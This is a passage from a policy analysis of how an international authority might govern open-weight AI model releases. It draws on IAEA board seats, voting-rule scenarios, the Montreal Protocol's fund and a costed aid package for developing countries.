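The IAEA's Board is the closest precedent, because its founders also had to balance states that had a dangerous technology against those that wanted it. The outgoing Board designates 13 members, broadly the states most advanced in nuclear technology worldwide or in their regions. The General Conference of all 182 member states elects the other 22 for two-year terms.

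Developing countries do much better in the elections. In 2025–26 they held 15 of the 22 elected seats but only three of the designated ones (Brazil, India and South Africa) (IAEA, 2025). Togo, elected in September 2025, has one vote, like the United States, but will leave after two years. The United States has sat on the Board since 1957 and can build up experience that short-term members lack.

The developing countries' narrow majority did not last. Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026) lists the 11 states elected to the IAEA board in September 2026, six of them G77 members. That reduces the number of G77 members on the board to 16, assuming Argentina took the designated seat that Brazil left for an elected one. With Mexico, which left the G77 in 1994, developing countries hold 17 seats, one short of a majority.

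Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces the arguments over seats on the IAEA's Board back to the 1950s. In the 1956 negotiations, India warned that a Board dominated by a few industrialised countries would create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. Egypt wanted states that claimed a seat for their technical superiority to prove that superiority. An AI authority could meet Egypt's demand more easily than the IAEA could, for instance by reserving seats for states whose companies had trained models with more than a published amount of compute.

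African governments also learned not to rely on informal promises. The negotiators had an unwritten understanding that Africa and the Middle East would get one of three elected seats not tied to a region. But Morocco, the region's candidate for that seat, lost at the first election in 1957. By 1962 the Board had so few African members that it invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership". An amendment guaranteeing the region three elected seats took effect the following year.

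The original distribution of seats has been very hard to change. In 1999 the General Conference approved an expansion to 43 seats, but two-thirds of member states must also formally accept it. By 2025, Mayhew reports, 68 had done so, but the requirement had risen to 120 because more states had joined the agency. Acceptances have averaged fewer than two a year, and at that rate the remaining 52 would take more than 26 years even if no more states joined. Twelve members, most of them developing countries, cannot stand for election because no regional group has admitted them. Developing countries would therefore have far more leverage over an AI authority's seats before signing its treaty than afterwards.

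Seats based on technical strength are also hard to take away. In June 2026 the European Union (2026) called it unacceptable that Russia held a designated IAEA seat while violating another member's territory, but acknowledged that the designation followed the agency's statute. A producer state that ignored an AI authority's refusals might similarly keep its seat.

#### Choosing experts instead of governments

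The UN chose its Scientific Panel from more than 2,600 candidates. Three UN bodies (the ITU, UNESCO and the office for digital technologies) reviewed them, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly, which appointed them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and the Assembly requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

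IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists panel members from Nigeria, Pakistan, Senegal, Uganda, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, among other countries. That is a wider range than most technical bodies have. But the members serve in a personal capacity, so a Ugandan expert has no duty to defend Uganda's interests, and Uganda cannot instruct her. Selecting individual experts this way would suit a release authority's evaluators better than its voting members.

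It would not keep politics out either. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the appointments because it believed the Russian nominee helped run a state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. Governments would probably argue much harder over appointing people who could block the release of a commercial product.

The safety institutes offer developing countries practical experience in testing models. The United States convened their network in November 2024 with nine other founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests in ten languages, including Swahili. But if an authority simply hired this network as its evaluator, most developing countries would have no part in choosing the tests, and neither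 would China, which was not a founding member.

### One release, five voting rules

A release authority could have a 35-seat board made up like the IAEA's in 2025–26, with the United States, China, 18 developing countries and 15 other states, most of them wealthy. If Alibaba asked to publish the weights of a large model that had shown some ability in tests to carry out cyberattacks, every member would vote, and the weights would stay private unless enough members approved.

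Under the two weighted rules, the United States and China have 17 votes each and every other member has two, for a total of 100. The developing countries together have 36 votes. A double majority requires separate majorities of the producer states and of the other members. Because there are only two producers, a decision needs the support of both, plus 17 of the other 33 members.

| Rule | Votes needed to approve | Could the 18 developing countries approve it alone? | Could they block it alone? | Could the United States block it alone? |
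|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 18 of 35 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two-thirds majority | 24 of 35 | No, six short | Yes, with six votes to spare | No |
| Weighted simple majority | 51 of 100 | No, 15 short | No, 14 short | No |
| Weighted 85% majority | 85 of 100 | No | Yes; eight of them would be enough | Yes |
| Double majority | Both producers and 17 of the other 33 | No | Yes, with one vote to spare | Yes |

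Suppose that China and all 18 developing countries want the release, while the United States and the other 15 oppose it. The supporters win by 19 votes to 16 under a simple majority, and by 53 to 47 under a weighted simple majority, because China's 17 votes make up for the developing countries' small individual shares. China and the United States, as rival producers, would then both have reason to seek developing countries' support. Under the other three rules, the authority refuses the release.

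The outcome also depends on what happens when neither side has enough votes. If Alibaba could publish unless enough members voted to refuse, the same 16 opponents would lose under all five rules. States might spend months negotiating the voting majority and give away as much influence in the clause that sets this default.

The 18 developing countries would be unlikely to vote as a bloc. Togo, Brazil and India each voted differently on China's complaint about export restrictions in 2024. Under a simple majority, the developing countries could no longer approve a release by themselves if one of them defected. An election like the IAEA's in September 2026 would have the same effect. Under a two-thirds rule, they could lose six votes and still block a release.

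Even a safe majority on the board could permit a release but could not make a company publish a model it wanted to keep closed. Alibaba could still change its mind about publishing, or China could refuse an export licence under its own law. Votes on the board would therefore protect a developing country that feared misuse more reliably than they would help one that wanted better models.

### Inclusion, speed and secrecy

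Giving more states a say would slow decisions, and the delays would also hurt the countries that inclusion is meant to help. The IAEA Board normally meets five times a year. If a release authority met that often, at even intervals, a model could wait up to ten weeks for a vote, on top of the time for testing. Open-weight models already lag behind the best closed ones, so a ministry waiting for a better base model would notice the extra delay.

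The authority could let its staff approve clear cases within, say, 30 days and send a model to the board only if five members asked for a vote. This would suit developing countries if they could find five members and saw the results in time to object. It would also give the staff a lot of power, which makes the choice of evaluators more important.

Including many countries is harder when some of the evidence must stay secret. Some test results would be too dangerous to circulate widely, and a company will not want 35 governments reading its trade secrets. Each region could nominate experts who, after passing a security check, would read the secret material and tell the region's governments whether it supports the proposed decision.

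Producer states could abuse the check by failing anyone they found inconvenient. The treaty could require written reasons for each rejection and guarantee the region a replacement, so that it never lost its place. Some disputes would remain, since intelligence agencies will rarely explain in writing why they distrust someone.

#### Sharing staff and taking turns

Regional evaluation centres could ease the staff shortage. If the 18 developing countries on the imagined board shared six analysts, each country would pay a third of a salary. Together the analysts could spend 12 weeks of work on each of 20 models a year, compared with two weeks for a single national engineer. They could test models through a secure connection to the developer's servers, so the weights would not have to be stored in more places where someone could steal them.

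Such centres might also have test results to trade. Brookings suggests that African researchers specialise in tests that developers neglect, such as those in African languages, and offer the results in exchange for access to models. A developer could refuse, but if an authority made these tests a condition of approval, the developer would have to give the researchers access.

With rotating seats, each country would serve only occasionally. If the 133 G77 members other than China shared 18 seats equally in two-year terms, each would serve about once every 15 years. The IAEA has had a milder version of this problem. In the late 1970s, Pakistan complained that states in Africa, and in the Middle East and South Asia, waited more than nine years on average between terms, compared with less than six elsewhere. A permanent regional centre would at least keep its knowledge when the seat passed to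 another country.

At any one time, 115 of those 133 countries would have no seat. The authority's published reasons would matter most to them. When the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel, Britain urged the Panel's members to publish how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements. A release authority could publish the same information about its own work, along with a summary of each decision that left out only the details that would help an attacker. A government without a seat could then see whether the authority had treated similar models alike, and appeal if it had not.

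### Would producer states accept being overruled?

The United States is unlikely to accept binding votes at the UN, given its response to the Scientific Panel. The panel only provides independent advice, yet the United States voted against appointing it, joined only by Paraguay, and called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. A later administration might take a different view.

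China supported the panel and asked it to treat capacity building as a core issue. Neither step required China to give anything up. But if a release authority decided by simple majority, the United States, the 15 other states and two developing countries could refuse the release of a Chinese model, and China has said nothing to indicate that it would accept such a decision.

Outside the UN system, powerful states have sometimes agreed to be overruled when they expected to gain from binding others. In 1995 the United States joined the World Trade Organization, where losing governments could not veto rulings on trade disputes. It won many cases and lost others, then began blocking the appointment of appeal judges, which required every member's agreement. Since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear appeals. If an AI authority appointed its evaluators or appeal panel by consensus,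 a single member could block its work in the same way.

The United States and China have also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, so neither country can block it alone. But American law allows the president to refuse such an inspection on national security grounds, and no member has ever demanded one.

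The two governments consider AI more decisive for their rivalry than the technology in either case. They would also give up more than most other members, which would give up very little because few states have companies close to a release threshold. The IAEA's founders faced a similar imbalance and left the nuclear-weapon states largely outside its controls. Those states accept inspections voluntarily and choose which facilities to offer.

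A double majority would be easier for producers to accept because neither the United States nor China could be overruled when approval was required. It would also give developing countries a veto if they voted together, which they lack under weighted simple-majority voting. But deadlocks would be frequent, since the United States and China would both have to approve every release. That might not matter much for a model that neither country felt strongly about. For a flagship model from either country, the rule on what happens after a deadlock would usually determine whether it was released.

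Developing countries might get further by asking for different majorities for different powers. Producer states would fight hardest to keep control over individual releases by their own companies. They have less reason to resist a shared vote on the threshold for small models, a right to see test results or an appeal open to importing countries. Developed and developing countries already have equal control over money in the committee that runs the Montreal Protocol's fund for protecting the ozone layer. But EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that governments' statements in Geneva said very little about which forum should deal with AI's risks to peace and security. It suggested that access to technology was the theme on which they could make commitments, so a shared vote on access may be easier to negotiate at the UN than one on those risks.

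## What terms could win developing countries' support?

Developing countries would have little reason to accept limits on open weights unless producer states gave them something in return. No government has offered such a bargain, so the terms below are inferences from what developing countries have asked for and what earlier treaties gave them.

| Term | Purpose | Main cost | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
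| Free zone below the release threshold | Keeps small base models available to adapt | Some small models may turn out to be dangerous | Everyone, since all would share the risk |
| Refusals that expire | Releases older models once defences have improved | Repeated tests, and some misuse after release | The developer, for the tests |
| Shared computing power | Lets countries run the models they can still download | Chips, electricity and engineers | Producer states and AI companies |
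| Local evaluation | Finds dangers in local languages and gives importers evidence they trust | Skilled staff | Producer states |
| Early access for cyber defenders | Gives them time to fix flaws before attackers have the model | Free service, and a risk of leaks | The developer |
| Compliance finance | Pays for new laws, reports and investigations | Salaries | Producer states |

The free zone would matter most to ministries that adapt models, but its safety risk would grow every year. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. If that continued, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP three years from now would match one that takes about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Guaranteeing the zone for about three years, renewable after a review, would protect ministries' plans without committing the authority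 indefinitely.

The same trend reduces the risk of letting a refusal expire. Two years after an authority refused a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, another developer could match it with about an eighth of the compute, so a permanent refusal would by then do less to keep that level of ability scarce. But the estimate describes general performance, so the authority should be able to renew a refusal if new tests show that the model is still dangerous.

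Early access would answer part of the case for open weights. In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. A national security team could use such a model through a supervised service while its weights stayed private. Even a team without access could catch some attacks by monitoring its network, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

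### How the Montreal Protocol won over developing countries

The most successful bargain of this kind concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Governments agreed to cut them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Rich countries had produced and used most of the CFCs, and India and China at first refused to give up a cheap technology that others had already benefited from. Both could have undone the cuts by making CFCs for their own growing markets, so rich countries needed them to join.

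The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per person a year a ten-year grace period. Rich countries had to end nearly all production and use by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

In 1990 governments added the Multilateral Fund to the Montreal Protocol. Through it, rich countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $1 million on new machines anyway, and CFC-free ones cost $1.4 million, the fund could pay the extra $400,000. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

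Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the fund's executive committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. Donors therefore cannot impose conditions that all the recipients oppose, and recipients cannot approve funding without donor support. The protocol also penalized countries that did not join by banning CFC trade with them.

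Donors have since contributed more than $4 billion and agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024–2026. Every UN member has joined the protocol. Almost all developing countries met the 2010 deadline, and the world has phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

The protocol worked less well on technology transfer. A foreign supplier reportedly quoted an Indian company $25 million for the technology to make a replacement refrigerant, and the company developed its own. There was also cheating. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within a few years.

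#### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

CFC producers could sell substitutes, and refrigerators still worked with them. The closest substitute for withheld model weights is an API, but a government can shut it off and a clinic without an internet connection can't use it.

CFCs were easier to regulate because few companies made them. Few companies train frontier models either, so this part of the comparison holds for now, but it will weaken as training gets cheaper. Copying a model also costs almost nothing, whereas making more CFCs requires a factory.

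The grace period would be even harder to apply to open-weight models. A developing country that kept using CFCs for ten years added a limited amount of pollution. If developers could publish dangerous weights in Nigeria for ten extra years, people everywhere could download them on the first day. Extra time would be safe only for duties such as passing laws and filing reports.

Cheating would also be much harder to detect. Monitoring stations can measure CFCs in the atmosphere, but a secret copy of a model leaves no such trace.

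The incremental costs of a restriction would be difficult to calculate. A ministry could compare the price of an API with the cost of running a published model, but nobody can say exactly what it would have built with a model that was never released. Governments setting up an AI fund would also have to decide whether China should receive money from it. China was the largest recipient of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, but in AI it is a producer state.

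### A harder case: vaccines for virus samples

Negotiators have struggled more with a bargain in which private companies must provide the benefits during an emergency. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Governments responded in 2011 with a World Health Organization (WHO) framework for pandemic influenza. Manufacturers that use the WHO's system for sharing flu viruses contribute a total of $28 million a year and sign advance contracts promising a share of their vaccines or other products in a pandemic.

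The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend the idea to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. The Assembly left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, with a target date of May 2026. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex.

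Governments were still divided over the annex in early 2026. Many developing countries wanted standard contracts that bound companies before they received samples or genetic data. Several countries with large drug industries wanted more flexibility. The United States, home to many of the largest manufacturers, had left the talks and was withdrawing from the WHO.

A general promise to share benefits was evidently much easier to agree on than the contract that would enforce it. An AI treaty that promised "equitable access" but left the computing power and money to a later annex could stall at the same point. Developing countries would already be bound by the limits on open-weight models, unless the treaty delayed those limits until the annex was finished.

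Indonesia also had something the companies needed. The closest equivalent in AI is data in languages that developers have neglected, and the South Centre wants countries to treat training data as a sovereign resource. Doing so gives them some leverage over material nobody has collected yet, such as recorded speech or medical conversations, but very little over text that companies have already copied from the internet.

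### What is on offer for AI

The main proposal is a Global Fund for AI, which a UN advisory body recommended in September 2024. The Secretary-General set out how it might work in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The fund would start with $1–3 billion and help the least prepared countries acquire a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models within two to four years. It would also help them with a national AI strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024.

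All the contributions would be voluntary. Besides ordinary grants, the report suggests that technology platforms donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion a year this way would require $2 trillion to $10 trillion in transactions. The report bases this idea on a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that rate, the AI fund would take almost eight years to raise $1 billion.

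António Guterres set a $3 billion target for an AI fund at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026). He called it less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The UN counts 92 countries as especially vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. An equal split would give each about $33 million. That is near the low end of Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of what the infrastructure to run models for a government's essential services would cost, and it would leave nothing for later years.

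The fund has advanced slowly. The UN's progress page, *Objective 5.9*, lists only one milestone, the submission of the Secretary-General's report. In July 2026, General Assembly president Annalena Baerbock said that the fund would not be set up before the session starting in September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). No government or company is known to have paid into it by late 2026.

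Other money exists, but much of it is hard to count. The Digital Cooperation Fund, a smaller UN fund, already supports joint projects, including open-source software for public services, according to its *DCF 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The Secretary-General's report warns that several large announcements named no clear source of funding. By its count, 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing from recent announcements, even if the $60 billion fund planned in Kigali covered the whole continent.

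Private investors are unlikely to fill the gap. AI attracted $258.7 billion in venture capital in 2025, but less than 1% of AI investment goes to social purposes, according to a white paper cited in Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind*. At the paper's launch in September 2026, an Emirati foundation signed an agreement to "explore" ways of helping communities use AI. The agreement states an intention and does not yet give ministries money to hire staff.

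The G77 has asked for finance, and the South Centre wants "measurable, financed, and auditable" results, but neither has made this a condition for accepting restrictions on open-weight models. A negotiator would still have to link finance to the restrictions.

### One package, with a price

The package below is an illustration. It covers the 133 G77 members other than China, and assumes that both producer states take part.

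- Free zone: anyone may publish a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Adapted versions do not count the compute used for their base model. The guarantee lasts three years at a time, and the authority can exclude a smaller model only if it fails a published test for dangerous abilities.
- Expiry: a refusal lapses after 12 months unless new tests justify renewing it.
- Computing power: each country gets 64 advanced chips, enough to run Kimi K3. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs $1.1 million per country and about $150 million in total each year.
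- Evaluation: five regional centres, at $20 million each, cost $100 million a year. Woodward and Rogoyski put evaluation and training for a single country at tens of millions a year, so sharing is essential.
- Cyber defence: national security teams get free, supervised access to refused models. Four specialists per country, at $30,000 each, cost $16 million a year.
- Compliance: $60 million a year would cover the laws, inspections and prosecutions even if every country had the full set of duties.

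The total is about $326 million a year, or $978 million over three years. That is close to the Multilateral Fund's current budget and just below the smallest size the UN suggested for the Global Fund for AI. Reliable electricity and internet connections would cost extra, as would the national models, at several million dollars each.

Developers could pay through a charge on API sales of models refused open release. If those sales came to $20 billion a year, a 1.7% charge would cover the full cost. The charge would fall on the companies that gain when open competitors disappear, giving them less reason to welcome refusals.

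The treaty would also need a penalty for non-payment. It could suspend importing countries' duties to report and inspect, and raise the charge until it covered the debt. This would be safer than publishing the refused weights, which would endanger everyone, including the countries owed the money. The Montreal Protocol has a milder version of this link, stating that developing countries' ability to comply depends on the promised finance and technology.

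### Three countries, three answers

| | India | Nigeria | Togo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Its developers face the same published tests as American and Chinese ones | Secure supply of small base models; chips to adapt them | Computing power, trained staff and help against attacks |
| Loses | The right to publish large models without permission | Quick access to the largest open models | Some future models, mostly through foreign hosts |
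| Could get elsewhere | Its own subsidised chips, foreign investment, Chinese models | Free Chinese and American models, as long as companies publish them | Chinese training and exports; grants from other donors |
| Likely answer | Only with real power in the authority | Probably yes, if the free zone is secure | Yes, if the money lasts |

#### India

Sixty-four chips would matter little to India, whose government already subsidises computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski report that India also has a supercomputer financed by the UAE. The Global Fund would also do little for India, because the UN wants to help the least prepared countries first.

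India would therefore judge the package by its effect on Indian developers. Most of their models would probably fall within the free zone at first, but the government has to think about what those developers will train in ten years. Money alone would not resolve that concern, but India might agree if it helped write the tests and hosted a regional centre.

India is also in a position to reject the treaty. Xi's proposed open-source zone would give it another source of models and training. More importantly, if India stayed out, it could one day publish models that the authority would have refused. That gives India some of the leverage it had in the 1990 negotiations over CFCs.

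#### Nigeria

Nigeria has more to gain from the free zone. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, the base of N-ATLaS, on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Nigeria could switch to a base model trained with more than ten times as much compute without needing anyone's permission.

The chips would help with work that no foreign company has done well. According to a Gates Foundation report cited by Gulf News, leading speech-recognition systems had error rates above 60% in Yoruba, compared with less than 6% in English. Nigerian engineers could use the chips to train better systems if someone also paid to record and transcribe Yoruba speech.

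Without a treaty, Nigeria can download Qwen for free without taking on any obligations. *The Janus-Face of Innovation* (Muğurtay, 2024) argues that cheap Chinese models attract developing countries even though the models avoid some political subjects. The package would have to compete with this free access. It would look attractive mainly if China joined the treaty, or if Nigerians had begun to doubt that Chinese companies would keep releasing open models. If China stayed outside, Nigeria would give up less by joining, because Chinese models would remain available, but the treaty would also protect it less from misuse.

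#### Togo

For Togo, $1.1 million worth of computing power a year and four more security specialists would be a large improvement, and the restrictions would take away few models it could run today. A ministry could use the computing power to run a large open model already in circulation, and the early-access scheme to look for flaws in the customs system or hospital records.

Togo could accept this and keep its place in WAICO, where China has promised training and easier exports for capacity building. If Chinese officials made it choose, its decision might depend on which side had already delivered something, and a confirmed place on a Chinese training course could outweigh a promised computer that had not arrived.

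Togo's main worry should be the end of the programme. The UN would make the Global Fund temporary, with an exit strategy once countries reached the fund's goals. Togo would still have to pay for electricity and replace worn-out chips after that. The limits on model weights should therefore not outlast the funding unless Togo agrees to extend them.

### Would producer states keep their promises?

Two recent international efforts to help developing countries missed their targets. In 2009 rich countries promised developing countries $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and by the OECD's count they first reached that amount in 2022. COVAX, the global scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to supply two billion doses in 2021 but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. It fell behind partly because India, one of its main suppliers, restricted exports during its own outbreak.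 A government under pressure at home may break a promise to poorer countries even when it is a developing country itself.

The most reliable way to protect promised aid is to collect the money before the restrictions begin. The vaccine alliance Gavi does this with bonds, according to the United Nations. Donors make legally binding pledges for 10–20 years, investors buy bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi can spend the money immediately. A donor that stopped paying would be defaulting on investors, which governments usually try harder to avoid than breaking a promise to a developing country such as Togo. Bonds could pay for chips and buildings, but they cannot force a company to keep an API open.

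### Would money buy silence instead of influence?

Donors could use the fund to keep control of decisions. Muğurtay points out that donors often give aid according to their own political and economic interests. The UN's proposed steering committee for the Global Fund would include donors, UN bodies and representatives of the countries receiving money, but the proposal does not promise equal numbers. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* warns that any new voluntary fund must be designed to prevent conflicts of interest.

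The risk is greatest when companies give services instead of money. The Secretary-General's report suggests that they could offer computing credits cheaply in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent. A ministry that built its systems around one company's credits might find it expensive to leave when they ran out. In July the UN also launched a commission on wider access to AI whose members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but no civil society representatives, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

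A committee split equally between developed and developing countries, like the Multilateral Fund's, would address much of this, especially if countries could spend their grants with any supplier. But producer states might be willing to share decisions about $326 million while keeping sole control of the threshold for restricting releases. Developing countries would need to settle both in the same treaty, because they would have much less to bargain with once they had accepted the money.

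### Why would producer states bother?

The United States and China could make a deal between themselves. They have already begun with a narrow one on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). At the Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". Two governments can also decide faster than the UN's 193 members. Baerbock herself called agreement among all of them "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker reports.

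This objection is the hardest to answer because most developing countries could not stop such a deal. Producer states needed India and China to cooperate to save the ozone layer, but they can keep a model's weights on a server in California without the cooperation of a country like Togo.

The countries restricting open-weight models would still need help from other countries. After a leak, they would want foreign police to trace attackers and foreign governments to remove copies. They would also want states with growing AI industries to follow the same rules, since withholding a model achieves little if a company in India or the UAE publishes an equivalent one. American companies also earn a rising share of their revenue abroad, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, which gives large importing countries some influence as customers.

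A few countries hold most of that leverage. Smaller countries would do best to join them early and insist on common terms, before India or the UAE could settle for a separate deal. Such groups can form outside the UN. France involved India, Brazil, Kenya and Egypt in this year's G7 discussions, according to Tanner and colleagues. A coalition like this could agree on a free zone and on what to ask for in return for cooperating much sooner than the General Assembly, then open the terms to everyone else.
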